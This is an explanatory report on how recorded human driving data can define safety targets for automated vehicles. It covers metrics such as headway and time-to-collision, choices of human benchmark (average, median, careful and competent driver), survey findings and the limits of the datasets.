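# Using recorded human driving to define safe automated driving

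## Two ways recorded traffic can define safe driving

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task within stated limits, without a human supervising. Before a company may put one on public roads, somebody has to decide how well it must drive. Human driving is the obvious benchmark because the system replaces human drivers. Engineers now have a great deal of naturalistic driving data, which are recordings of people driving normally on public roads, collected by instrumented cars, drones over motorways and sensors at junctions. They use these recordings to write rules for automated cars, to build model drivers to compare the cars with, and to recreate critical moments in simulators.

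Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) on a motorway when another car moves into its lane 12 metres ahead. The car behind could brake firmly to restore its distance at once, at some risk to whoever is following it. It could also ease off and let the gap grow over the next ten seconds. If the car ahead is going faster, the car behind could just keep its speed.

Human drivers mostly do very little when another car cuts in close ahead. In *Why Studying Cut-ins?*, Lu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used drone recordings of German motorways to identify 458 cut-ins where the gap was under 10 metres as the other car started to move across. Around that moment the following drivers' strongest deceleration averaged about 0.12 m/s², which a passenger would hardly notice. Over the two seconds after the other car crossed the line, their changes of speed added up to about 0.3 m/s,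 or 1 km/h. The trajectories don't show whether the drivers could see that the other car was pulling away, were used to such cut-ins, or weren't looking. The developers of an automated car still have to choose its response in advance, and whoever approves the car has to judge that choice.

### Where the system drives

Engineers commonly classify driving automation on a scale from the standards body SAE International. From Level 3 up, an automated driving system (ADS) is responsible for getting the vehicle through traffic, although the human remains responsible at lower levels, even with a lot of electronic help. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) concludes that developers, who used to show that an assistance system and its driver worked safely together, now have to show that the vehicle itself behaves safely among other road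 users.

The "stated limits" are called the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the developer designs the ADS. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from tests at the University of Michigan, where the domain was typical American city streets with a 30 mph limit, in daytime and in sunny or cloudy weather. The motorway cut-in falls outside that domain, so a system with those limits does not need to handle it. The domain also limits which recordings are useful, because how people drive on an icy road at night is poor evidence of how a car should drive in town on a dry afternoon.

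### Specifying the driving or specifying the result

A regulator could write two kinds of specification. A behavioural specification covers how the car drives, including how far back to stay, which gap to take and how soon to brake. An outcome specification sets how many crashes per mile are acceptable and lets the developer decide how the car drives.

Outcome targets already exist in standards and law. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) cites the international standard ISO 21448, which counts accidents per kilometre, and EU regulation 2022/1426, which counts them per hour to remove the effect of speed. The choice of unit matters because one crash per million kilometres is one per 10,000 hours for a car averaging 100 km/h, but one per 40,000 hours at 25 km/h.

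An outcome target directly tracks the crashes people want to reduce, but it takes a long time to check. Wang and colleagues cite a calculation from German fatality figures that a developer would need 6.62 billion test kilometres to show, at the 5% significance level, that an automated car was about twice as good as human drivers. By contrast, following distance can be measured every second the car is behind another one. Safety engineers call behavioural measures "leading" and crash counts "lagging". *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) recommends checking how well the leading measures correlate with safety outcomes, and using the results to improve both the measures and their thresholds. Without that check, a developer could spend years improving a measure that has little to do with injuries.

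A vehicle can pass one kind of specification and fail the other. Liu and colleagues ran Autoware.Universe, an open-source ADS, through both kinds of test in simulation. For the cut-in test, they set up 36 cases, ran each three times, and counted any collision as a failure. The system passed, with no collisions in 108 runs. They then let it drive laps of a simulated town among randomly varying traffic. It crashed an estimated 3.01 times per thousand miles, about a thousand times the rate for human drivers in Michigan, which is 3.00 per million miles. The researchers gave the software the true positions of everything around it, so perception errors did not cause the crashes.

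Part of the explanation is that cut-ins were only one of 14 skills on the list, and the system failed eight of the others. In one of those failures, the car had right of way and still crashed. It had priority in roundabouts over vehicles waiting to enter, but it kept going until an aggressive driver was already in its path, and the two collided. In a separate test of its response to merging vehicles, 46% of runs ended in a collision.

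In the opposite case, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports fewer injury crashes than human drivers but has faced regulatory action over how its cars drive. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) describes the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. California still barred the cars from freeways in November 2026, after several had driven into a construction closure. Waymo said nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. That same month, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the federal safety regulator had begun examining whether a software update had stopped Waymo's cars from passing school buses with their red lights flashing or stop arms out. Most of the incidents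 came after the date Waymo gave for completing the fix.

A low crash rate does not resolve either complaint. The rule against passing stopped buses protects the occasional child who runs out from behind one, but this happens so rarely that a fleet could break the rule for a long time before its crash rate rose.

### Three measures of closeness

Behavioural specifications need quantities that a computer can work out from positions and speeds. Three of them come up constantly.

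- Time headway is the time a following car needs, at its present speed, to cover the distance to the car ahead. Divide the gap by the follower's speed: 12 m ÷ 30 m/s = 0.4 s.
- Time to collision (TTC) is the time until two road users would collide if neither changed speed or direction. For one car behind another, divide the gap by the closing speed: 12 m ÷ 4 m/s = 3 s.
- Post-encroachment time is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it. Subtract the departure from the arrival: a pedestrian clears the spot at 10.0 s, a car gets there at 11.5 s, and the answer is 1.5 s.

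Time-to-collision (TTC) is the oldest of these measures; *HERMES* (2026), a paper on predicting conflicts at junctions, traces it to 1972. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) notes that regulators in several countries use headway for official advice and as the threshold for fines. Post-encroachment time suits crossings, but it can't be calculated when a pedestrian stops short and waits, because there is no departure time to subtract. TTC can still detect such an encounter. *Evaluating Pedestrian Risks in Shared Spaces Through Autonomous Vehicle Experiments* (2025) describes an experiment with people walking across a vehicle's track, where the researchers could calculate post-encroachment time only for those who crossed in front.

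Headway and TTC can indicate different levels of danger at the same instant, especially during a cut-in. While the car cutting in is faster than the car behind it, the gap is growing and TTC has no value, because at their current speeds the two cars will never collide. Headway at that moment is still very short, at 0.4 s. It measures how exposed the follower is if something changes, which TTC doesn't capture because it applies only when the cars are already on a collision course.

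One cut-in in front of an automated car, replayed in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026), went through both stages. The human driver started the lane change with a 12-metre gap and was moving faster than the automated car, so TTC was undefined. The driver then braked, and TTC fell to 1.1 s by the end of the lane change. The automated car slowed, bringing TTC back above 3 s within another three seconds. A rule based only on TTC would not have called for a response at the start, when there was most time to act. Using headway alone would have required one even if the other driver had kept pulling away, as most presumably do.

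The measures also need thresholds. In the Michigan tests of pedestrian crossings, Liu and colleagues classed a post-encroachment time below one second as aggressive. Six of 150 runs were below that threshold, although none of the 150 ended in a collision. They also judged that the system over-reacted to the car cutting in in 81% of cases. Whether a car that never hits anything but brakes too much counts as safe depends on what the threshold is for, and whoever sets it must justify the number.

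### From what drivers do to what they should do

Every method that turns naturalistic driving data into a safety rule has to move at some point from what people do to what a driver should do. It is often hard to see where that step was made.

The two can differ widely. Beale and Ali (2025), in *Summarizing Normative Driving Behavior From Large-Scale NDS Datasets for Vehicle System Development*, summarised 34 million miles of recorded American driving. On roads with a 65 mph limit, drivers aged 16 to 19 covered about 77% of their miles at speeds from the limit up to 15 mph above it. When they were behind another car, their headway was under 1.5 s for about 48% of the miles, compared with about 30% for drivers aged 65 to 69. The data therefore don't give a single "human" headway. The word "normative" in the title can also mislead, because Beale and Ali use it to mean typical, while philosophers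 and lawyers use it for what ought to be.

In *Being good (at driving)*, Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Waymo, distinguish the two using terms from social philosophy. Empirical expectations are beliefs about what others will do, and normative expectations are beliefs about what others ought to do. People expect some drivers to speed or drive drunk, but don't think they should. The two kinds of expectation nearly match for infant car seats, since a 2021 study found that 98.8% of American children under one rode in them.

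Typical behaviour arguably deserves some weight just for being typical, because other people plan around it. Huang, Zhang and Peng (2018), in *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior*, worried that designers who thought only about safety and efficiency would produce cars that behaved very differently from those around them. A car that brakes hard for every harmless cut-in, for example, is a problem for the driver behind it. But this argument only supports being predictable, and predictable driving can still be dangerous, as tailgating often is.

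One common way to define safe driving from recordings is to select good drivers and copy them. This is the idea behind the "careful and competent driver" in many regulations. Selecting these drivers requires a standard of good driving that comes from outside the recordings. *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets* (Olleja, 2026) discusses asking volunteers to drive carefully, or taking a percentile, such as the 80th, to represent a reasonably safe driver. Percentiles are harder to use when there are several things to measure. If one driver in five meets the target for following distance, one in five meets it for braking and one in five for lane position, and the three are unrelated, then only one driver in 125 meets all three. Real habits are related, so the true figure would be less extreme, but drivers who meet every target may still be rare.

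Another way is to keep all recorded driving except what ended in a crash. This removes almost nothing, because at the Michigan rate of three crashes per million miles, a driver averages about 333,000 miles between crashes. Nearly all the tailgating in the recordings therefore ended safely too. Olleja uses the term "satisficing" for the underlying problem, which is that people settle for what is good enough at the time, so the sensors record that rather than the best they could do. An engineer could also remove near-crashes, where only a rapid evasive manoeuvre prevented a crash, but this would start to exclude drivers who brake hard for somebody else's mistake, and they may be the best examples in the dataset. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues point out that hard braking is a common way of avoiding a collision, and that penalising it could discourage drivers from braking hard when they need to.

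The second way starts with a rule justified on other grounds and uses recordings only to fill in the numbers. For example, the rule that a car should stay far enough back to stop if the car ahead brakes hard rests on physics and on a view about who is responsible for a rear-end crash. Recordings can show how hard cars brake and how long drivers take to react. The best-known rule of this type is Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), a set of formulas that the company Mobileye published in 2017. Test designers do something similar when they use recordings to find which situations are reasonably foreseeable and then require a car to cope with them. Liu and colleagues, for instance, graded the difficulty of their cut-in tests by how rarely human drivers had braked as hard as each one required.

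This looks like the soundest of the three, since the rule won't allow tailgating just because drivers in the data do it. However, setting the numbers still takes judgement. Somebody has to choose which reaction time to assume, and at 30 m/s every extra half-second adds 15 metres to the required gap. They also have to choose how unlikely an event must be before the rule can ignore it. Olleja gives the example of a narrow street with parked cars on both sides. A car that must never hit a child who steps out suddenly would have to drive there far more slowly than careful people do now. He thinks the problem will stay open until people agree on what counts as safe enough.

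## Which human driver to compare with

People usually say an automated car is safe enough if it is at least as safe as a human driver. Human drivers vary so much in how safely they drive that two people can agree on this standard and still expect very different levels of safety.

*Automated Vehicles* (2022) describes a consultation on self-driving by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, the official bodies that review British law. They offered three standards for the car: as safe as a competent and careful human driver, as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average human driver. Of 89 responses, 24 favoured the standard based on the average driver, 22 the one based on the competent and careful driver, and 5 the one based on the driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault.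 The other 38 wanted a variation on one of these or something else.

Between them, the proposals in circulation use six comparisons:

- the average over all miles, which is every crash divided by every mile, drunk or sober;
- the median driver, with as many safer drivers on one side as more dangerous ones on the other;
- the attentive and sober driver;
- the careful and competent driver, a standard that courts already use;
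- the driver who never causes a crash, though other people may still run into them;
- the safest given percentage of drivers, such as the top 5%.

"As safe as typical humans" could mean the average or the median, and the two can be far apart.

### The average driver and the typical driver

In an invented population of 1,000 people who each drive 10,000 miles, 900 crash at a rate of once per million miles and the other 100 at a rate of 11 per million. The safer group has 9 crashes in 9 million miles, and the more dangerous group has 11 in 1 million. Together they have 20 crashes in 10 million miles, so the mean rate is 2 per million miles, while the median driver's rate is 1 per million.

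If human drivers average two crashes per million miles but the typical driver has only one, a fleet of automated cars that has 1.5 is 25% safer than the average and 50% more dangerous than the typical driver. A company would presumably advertise the comparison with the average.

The fleet's effect on total crashes depends on whose driving it replaces. If everybody switches, crashes fall from 20 to 15. If only the safer 900 drivers switch, the total rises to 24.5, because the fleet has 13.5 crashes on their miles and the dangerous hundred still have 11. If only the dangerous hundred switch, the total falls to 10.5. So the average is the right comparison only when the fleet takes over a cross-section of everyone's driving. Some consultees similarly told the Law Commissions that automated buses should be compared with other buses, because buses are much safer than motor vehicles as a whole.

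The comparison also depends on the drivers having equal mileage. If each of the dangerous hundred drove only half as far, the population would have 14.5 crashes in 9.5 million miles, or 1.53 per million, and the fleet would barely beat it. The average of the drivers' individual rates would still be 2 per million miles. Anyone using "average" therefore has to say whether they are averaging over miles or people.

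The median has a worse problem, which is that nobody can measure it from crash records. RoSPA's *Automated vehicles* (2025), a British safety charity's response to a government consultation, estimates that a typical UK driver covers about 285,000 miles in a lifetime, and that a serious or fatal collision happens roughly once every one to two million miles. That is 0.14 to 0.28 such collisions per lifetime, so at least seven in ten drivers never have one. The median driver's record is therefore zero, which no fleet can beat. A regulator would want to know drivers' underlying risk, but most of their records look the same.

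Counting minor crashes helps only a little in ranking drivers by safety. Goodall (2021), in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, notes that the 3,546 people in the largest American recording study had 1,148 crashes, so a large share had none. A target such as "as safe as the safest 1%" could therefore require the car never to crash. Goodall thinks insurers might build a proper ranking by combining claims with mileage from satellite tracking, but they rarely publish that data.

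### How far bad driving raises the average

The same recording study, SHRP 2, gives some idea of what the average would be without the bad moments. Analysts reviewed its crashes and 19,732 short samples of ordinary driving, and noted whether the driver was drunk, tired, distracted or driving incautiously. Driving counts as "model" when none of these applies.

Goodall wanted to find the crash rate for model driving alone. Model driving accounted for 12.3% of 905 crashes, but Goodall had to calculate its share of ordinary driving indirectly. Distraction appeared in 68.3% of the crashes and 51.9% of the ordinary driving samples, and earlier researchers had found that it doubled the crash rate compared with model driving. These figures imply that model driving made up about 18.7% of all driving. Since that 18.7% produced 12.3% of the crashes, the crash rate for all driving was about 1.5 times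 the rate for model driving.

| Driving included | Crashes per million miles | Reduction from all driving |
|---|---|---|
| All driving | 20.2 | – |
| Sober | 20.1 | 0.5% |
| Rested | 20.1 | 0.6% |
| Not impaired in any way | 19.5 | 3% |
| Cautious | 14.8 | 27% |
| Attentive | 13.5 | 33% |
| Model driving | 13.5 | 33% |
| With a child in the rear seat | 6.7 | 67% |

Removing drunk driving hardly changes the results here, because the study's crashes include low-speed bumps that did no damage, and drunk drivers cause few of those. Drunk driving plays a larger part in deaths. Philip Koopman (2024), of Carnegie Mellon University, puts the share of American road deaths involving alcohol or other impairment at 28%, with 26% involving speed, 9% distraction and 2% drowsiness. These categories overlap, since a drunk driver may also be speeding, so the percentages can't be added together.

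If drink caused all of that 28% of deaths, and drunk miles are few enough to ignore, the 2018 American death rate of 1.13 per 100 million miles would fall to about 0.81 for sober drivers. "As safe as a sober driver" is therefore a much harder target than "as safe as average" for deaths, but nearly the same target for crashes of every kind. Excluding distracted drivers seems to have the opposite effect, raising the target more for all crashes than for deaths, although Goodall warns that police records capture distraction and fatigue poorly, so the 9% may well be too low.

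The effect of inexperience is harder to quantify. RoSPA reports that one in five new drivers crashes in their first year. Because this figure is per driver, it doesn't show how much novices raise the average crash rate per mile, which depends on their share of the country's driving.

Model driving should not be treated as the human limit. In the last row of the table, people driving with a child in the back crashed at half the model-driving rate. They may have been taking more care, or driving at safer times and on safer roads, and the rates alone can't separate these explanations.

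*Better Than Whom?*, an essay in the newsletter Changing Lanes, notes that Waymo also compares its cars with an imaginary driver who is never impaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. Olleja calls such constant attention "superhuman" and worries that requiring it could delay systems that would already reduce harm.

### Careful, competent and blameless

Courts use the phrase "careful and competent driver" to judge how someone drove at a particular moment, whatever their record. Someone who drives well for thirty years and then hits a cyclist while reading a text has fallen below the standard. RoSPA places the standard above the average driver, but also accepts that careful and competent people have momentary lapses. Whether the comparison includes those lapses makes a large difference. Drivers in the SHRP 2 samples were distracted about half the time, so a driver who is always attentive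 is a composite of attentive moments from many people's driving.

A standard of conduct works well for judging a manoeuvre, but it doesn't provide a crash rate, because nobody has counted the miles people drive while meeting it. The International Underwriting Association told the Law Commissions that it supported the standard but needed a clear and quantifiable definition. Others suggested ways to define it more precisely. Cycling UK wanted cars never to drive in a way that would lose points in a driving test. Thatcham Research, which tests cars for insurers, proposed a competent human using the most advanced driver assistance on sale.

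The few people who chose the driver without an at-fault accident mostly did so because this standard seemed easier to measure. But it could describe nearly everyone or a much smaller group, depending on the period, since most drivers get through a year without causing a crash and many get through a lifetime. It also ignores crashes that a good driver would have prevented, if the driver being judged wasn't at fault. The simulated car that kept going into a roundabout while an aggressive driver pulled out might well have met the standard, because it had priority. So might a car that brakes sharply for no reason and is hit from behind.

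Fault is still worth considering, because even a perfect automated fleet would be involved in crashes while people were driving around it. A target of no crashes would count those drivers' mistakes against the fleet.

### What has to be fixed

To give "as safe as" a definite meaning, somebody has to choose the driver and also settle at least the following.

- The roads. People have fewer injury crashes per mile on motorways than on urban or rural roads. Countries differ as well: the Law Commissions wanted British drivers as the comparison because some American states and EU countries have more than four times the British rate of road deaths.
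- The conditions. If a system's operational design domain excludes snow, the human figures have to exclude it too. Otherwise the system gets credit for staying at home.
- The vehicle. Koopman (2023), in testimony to Congress, noted that the American average of about one death per 100 million miles includes people without seat belts and cars too old to have modern safety systems. A new automated car could beat that figure partly by being new.
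- The severity. As the alcohol figures show, the same exclusion can change one baseline by half a percent and another by more than a quarter.
- The people harmed. Per mile travelled, American bus passengers die at about a twentieth of the rate of people in cars. Per mile driven, buses injure almost twice as many people outside the vehicle as cars do.
- The year. If human drivers' crash rate fell by 2% a year, it would be 18% lower after ten years. A fleet that had been 10% better than humans at the start, and stayed as it was, would by then be worse than them.

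Choosing to measure injuries per mile or per hour can reverse a ranking. Buses injure more people outside the vehicle per mile than cars do, but fewer per hour, because buses are slower. Goodall recommends using vehicle-miles and vehicle-hours together, since miles alone make a fleet that stays on empty freeways look safer than it is, and hours alone would do the same for one that idled in car parks. Person-miles are a worse measure, because a company could improve its figures by carrying more riders per vehicle.

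*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) similarly argues that a credible target should use loss rates for the domain where the car will drive and consider how the risk is distributed among different people, instead of relying on a national figure for deaths.

### What a lower total can hide

Even if an automated fleet is safer overall than the human drivers it is compared with, it may make the roads more dangerous for some people. Goodall imagines automated cars that kill 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians, and suggests that people may reject them even though they save 900 lives overall.

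The argument for accepting the trade is that each of the 1,000 matters as much as each of the 100. The argument against it is that pedestrians did not choose the new risk and get little of the benefit. Driverless Futures?, one of the groups that responded to the Law Commissions, thought the public could legitimately object if the cars mainly benefited their users. The trade could also affect many people. Transport for London counted 3,147 deaths and serious injuries among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists in 2019, compared with 575 among people in cars.

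A regulator can apply the target to each group separately. The Law Commissions recommended roughly this when they said that existing groups should not face greater risks than they do now. But each group has fewer crashes to count, so reaching a firm answer takes longer.

Crashes that a human driver would have avoided are harder to judge. Koopman told Congress that people used to say a car with so many sensors would never do something as stupid as run into a stopped bus, and that one did in San Francisco in 2023. If the only question is how many people get hurt this year, it doesn't matter that a human would have avoided that crash, as long as the fleet prevents five others that a human would have had. But Koopman and Widen, in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, treat avoiding negligent driving by the computer as a separate requirement. The law already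 treats people this way, since a driver who runs a red light can't offer a good record as a defence.

The Law Commissions use prison sentences to explain the objection to making the average driver the target. Courts in England and Wales imprisoned 3,214 people between 2009 and 2018 for causing death or serious injury by driving. Society regards what those people did as an aberration. If the average includes them, an automated car could meet the target even if it occasionally drove as badly as a drunk driver.

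Cars that run the same software also share its faults. If the software misreads a certain kind of lane closure, all the cars will tend to misread it, as several Waymo cars apparently did in California. Human lapses are mostly independent, since one driver looking at a phone doesn't make another do so. KPMG raised a similar concern with the Law Commissions, arguing that machine learning could magnify an error in a way that doesn't happen with a human mistake.

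One advantage of shared faults is that a developer can fix them in every car at once, which nobody can do for drivers' phone use. Once a company knows about a fault and could repair it or keep its cars out of the conditions that trigger it, continuing to run the cars without doing either is a decision, and a good overall record doesn't make that decision reasonable. Shared faults also make the record weaker evidence of future safety. Last year's crash rate predicts next year's only if the software behaves the same way, and one update can change every car overnight.

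### How much better than average

Some people would nevertheless allow automated cars on the road as soon as they are safer than the average human driver, because human drivers are killing people in the meantime. In RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves modeled 500 possible futures. In one, Americans could buy cars 10% safer than the average driver from 2020. The cars became about 90% safer by 2035 and drove 80% of all miles after 40 years, saving an estimated 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators waited until 2040 for nearly perfect cars, which then spread faster but saved only 580,000 lives. Early introduction saved more lives in the long term in every future modeled.

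Much of that gap comes from the 20-year delay and from the assumption that cars improve mainly by driving a lot of miles on public roads. If developers could reach the same quality with small fleets and simulators, the gap would be smaller. The 10% improvement is also relative to the mean. In the invented population, that gives the car a rate of 1.8, which is 80% worse than the rate of 1 that most buyers already have. Kalra thought the right answer was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. She also thought a backlash after a crash could stop the industry and lead to the most deaths of all.

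Bryan Reimer of MIT suggested a compromise to the Law Commissions. Automated cars would start 5 to 10% better than human drivers, and the requirement would rise by another 5% every other year. The Institute of Highway Engineers wanted 75% fewer casualties on the same types of road from the start, arguing that the industry had promised a big improvement and should be held to it.

The technical term for outperforming human drivers overall is "positive risk balance". The German government's Ethics Commission required it in 2017. Koopman and Widen summarise that requirement as being no worse than human drivers, while others use the term to mean being strictly safer. It is hard to object to as a minimum requirement. Nobody in the Law Commissions' project claimed that the economic or social benefits of automated cars would justify more injuries.

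A positive risk balance is weaker as a complete standard, because "no worse than human drivers" doesn't specify which drivers. It also compares only total harm, so by itself it would allow harm to shift from some road users to others, or a fault to be shared across a fleet. The Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders, the British car industry's trade body, supported a positive risk balance with the added condition of "avoiding unreasonable risks". This condition at least gives a regulator grounds to reject a particular hazard in a fleet whose total looks good.

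Vision Zero is the Swedish principle that no death on the roads is acceptable and that the people who design the road system are more responsible for preventing deaths than individual road users are. By contrast, a target based on human drivers seems to treat as normal something like the 1,624 deaths on British roads that RoSPA reports for 2023. Transport for London, which aims to eliminate deaths and serious injuries on its network by 2041, told the Law Commissions that it wanted automated cars to be safer than a competent and careful driver and to keep improving.

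The difficulty is that a car that had to rule out every crash would crawl, as in Olleja's example of the narrow street. People might not accept such a car, and safety would suffer if they went back to driving themselves. Vision Zero doesn't require a car that avoids every collision, because it concerns deaths and serious injuries and relies on speed limits and road design as well as on cars. It is a good reason to keep raising the standard, but it doesn't give an approval authority a criterion for deciding which car to accept this year.

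Koopman doubts that the statistics will decide the matter. In *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles* he predicts that after each dramatic crash people will ask whether a human driver would have done better. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* similarly argues that companies need to deal with "hot-spots" of risk, because stories about them easily overwhelm an abstract average.

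Judging a fleet crash by crash leaves out the crashes it prevents. Someone who looked only at the failures of seat belts would think badly of them for the same reason. Still, judging each crash is a reasonable way to find out what needs fixing, and a regulator can do it without withdrawing a fleet that is safer overall. The Law Commissions proposed roughly this approach, in which authorities would normally leave a car's authorisation in place after an incident within the accepted total but could still impose penalties and order improvements.

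### What people ask for

Surveys suggest that most people want much more than average safety. One common explanation is that they think they are better than average themselves. Goodall cites a 1981 study by Svenson in which 88% of American drivers rated themselves safer than the average driver. They could all be right if "average" means the mean, because most drivers can be safer than the mean, as 90% are in the invented population. But at most half of drivers can be safer than the median, and in a 2019 survey of 504 people by Nees, 81% rated themselves safer than the median driver.

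Nees then asked how safe an automated car should be before it could use public streets. The median respondent wanted it 8.7 percentile points above their rating of their own driving, and most people chose a level between the 95th and 99th percentiles. These answers are hard to interpret. Goodall imagines a driver who is really at the 40th percentile, believes they are at the 70th, and asks for a car at the 90th. They may want a car that is as safe as one of the best drivers on the road, or one that is 20 points better than they are, which would be at the 60th percentile.

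Overconfidence can't be the whole explanation. Liu, Yang and Xu surveyed 499 residents of Tianjin, China, also in 2019, and asked each of them about either human drivers or automated cars, not both. Half of those asked about human drivers would accept 0.20 deaths per 100 million miles, while half of those asked about automated cars would accept only 0.028. This sevenfold gap appeared without anyone having to rank their own driving. The absolute numbers are less trustworthy, because the researchers gave people a figure for the current American death rate that was about a quarter of the true one.

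The British Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes a slower method, which used six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and the villages around Acle in Norfolk. Drivers and non-drivers were in separate groups. The participants asked an expert questions, heard about road casualties and the "careful and competent" benchmark, and sorted cards describing traffic incidents and kinds of evidence. They also filled in an online survey five to seven days before the workshop and another after it.

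Before the workshops, 37.9% thought the benchmark was a reasonable way to judge automated cars, and afterwards 72.6% did. Most of the change came from people who had been unsure, whose share fell from 44.8% to 16.7%. Opposition fell from 17.2% to 10.7%.

The rise is weaker evidence about the words "careful and competent" than it might seem, because many participants found the phrase vague and accepted it only once they understood it as a higher standard than the average driver, which the organisers explained with a graph. Without that explanation, participants interpreted the phrase very differently. One thought that half of all drivers were careful and competent, while others wanted the benchmark to mean the top 5%. Most of the participants who drove believed that the majority of people on the road already met the standard, but none of the non-drivers in Leicester believed this. The sample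 was also small and not representative, so the 72.6% figure is not an estimate for the country.

Participants quite consistently rejected the average driver as the standard. When the organisers described a crash, participants rarely excused it and tended to say that a careful and competent driver would have avoided it, much as Koopman would expect. However, one non-driver said "we give human drivers a certain level of leniency" and thought automated cars should get the same chance.

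When the 84 people were asked afterwards what evidence of safety they would trust most, 35 chose independent certification or audits, 16 chose real casualty figures, and 11 chose a comparison with a careful and competent driver. Many of them seem to have cared more about who checked the system than about which human driver it was compared with.

### When the target makes sense

"As safe as typical humans" is coherent when it refers to a defined set of miles. For example, a regulator could require that on 30 mph city streets in dry daylight, a fleet injure no more people per million miles than sober drivers of recent cars did on the same streets in 2025, with pedestrians, cyclists and vehicle occupants counted separately. People could disagree about whether that target was strict enough, but they would all mean the same thing by it. The fleet would also have to replace roughly the kind of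 driving in the comparison, or meeting the target wouldn't show that the roads had become safer. The regulator would still need separate rules for conduct that is unacceptable even when the fleet's injury rate is low, such as passing a stopped school bus.

If "typical" means the median driver, it doesn't work as a target for serious crashes, because that driver hasn't had one. It does work for things people do all the time. Recordings can show how large a gap the median driver waits for at a junction, or how much distance they leave to the car ahead at 60 mph, though that distance may well be too short.

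## Collecting traffic recordings and checking what they can show

Engineers collect naturalistic driving data either by putting sensors in cars and following the same drivers for months, or by filming one stretch of road and recording every vehicle that passes. Instrumented cars show more about the driver but less about the surrounding traffic than fixed cameras do. Neither method captures many serious crashes.

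### Where the recordings come from

The largest study with instrumented cars is SHRP 2, which Goodall used to estimate the crash rate for model driving. According to the US Transportation Research Board's summary, *What is the SHRP 2 Safety Data*, more than 3,500 volunteers aged 16 to 98 in six states took part, most for one to two years. Their cars recorded speed, acceleration, braking, lane position, forward radar data, and video of the road and of the driver's face and hands. The data cover about 35 million miles.

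In the much smaller Shanghai Naturalistic Driving Study, 60 drivers took turns in five cars and covered about 161,000 km. The European i-DREAMS project recorded drivers in five countries but began giving them warnings and feedback after the first few weeks, so only the recordings from those weeks show how they drove without intervention.

The best-known drone dataset is highD, recorded above six stretches of German motorway in 2017 and 2018. *Can non-crash naturalistic driving data be an alternative to crash data* (Olleja, Bärgman and Lübbe, 2022) describes 60 recordings of about 17 minutes each, with about 110,000 vehicles in total. Positions in highD are typically accurate to within 10 cm. Later drone datasets cover junctions, roundabouts and motorway slip roads.

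Roadside cameras produce similar data from a fixed height. The NGSIM recordings, for example, include 45 minutes of traffic on each of two California freeways in 2005. Automated vehicles also record the road users around them, and Waymo has published more than 570 hours of these logs in short clips.

| Recording | How long it follows one driver | What it misses | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHRP 2 (instrumented cars) | One to two years | Much of the traffic to the sides | By licence |
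| highD (drone) | About 420 m | The driver's face, and anything outside the frame | Free for research |
| NGSIM (roadside cameras) | A few hundred metres | The same as highD | Free to anyone |
| Waymo Open Motion (fleet logs) | Up to 20 seconds | Other drivers' faces, and clips Waymo didn't publish | Free for non-commercial use |

Fleet logs have two further problems as evidence of normal driving. Waymo chose many of the clips because they contained interesting interactions, so the clips can't show how often such interactions happen. People may also drive differently around an automated car, so *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* compares the gaps drivers leave when they cut in front of Waymo's cars with those they leave when they cut in front of each other.

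### Which drivers and which roads

The mix of volunteers affects any average. In Beale and Ali's figures, headways under 1.5 s made up about 48% of following miles for teenagers and 30% for drivers in their late sixties, so a dataset with equal mileage from both groups would give 39%. If teenagers drove only a tenth of the miles, the figure would be about 32%, with no change in how anyone drove. An analyst can correct for age by reweighting the miles, but not for whatever makes some people willing to have a camera record their face for a year.

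Car companies often use their own staff instead of volunteers. Olleja used Volvo recordings of trips driven by employees or people hired to collect data. Some may have had special training, and their trips could start and end at company sites. He warns that such a group probably includes few young or elderly people.

The place and time of a recording also limit what it can show. The highD drones filmed only straight motorway, mostly in fairly dense traffic where vehicles travelled at similar speeds. One of the most dangerous places on a motorway is the back of a traffic jam, where cars arrive at full speed behind stationary ones. A drone would record this only if it were hovering over the right few hundred metres at the right time. SHRP 2 covers many more kinds of road, but it recorded cars only in the United States, between 2010 and 2013. A developer who uses it for a German motorway has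 to assume that neither the country nor the decade makes much difference.

### Errors in speed and acceleration

Software calculates speeds and accelerations from the positions a drone records, and this magnifies small errors in position. The highD video has 25 frames per second, so successive positions are 0.04 s apart. If every position had an independent error of 10 cm, the error in speed from one frame to the next would be about 0.1 × √2 ÷ 0.04 = 3.5 m/s. The error in acceleration would be about 0.1 × √6 ÷ 0.04² = 150 m/s², roughly fifteen times a car's hardest braking.

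The real errors are much smaller, because neighbouring frames tend to be wrong in the same direction and the software smooths the result. Smoothing by comparing positions a full second apart would reduce the acceleration error to about 0.24 m/s², but it would also flatten any braking that lasted less than a second. Even that error is twice the average reaction that Lu and colleagues found when another car cut in close ahead, so no one could tell from a single trajectory whether the driver had reacted.

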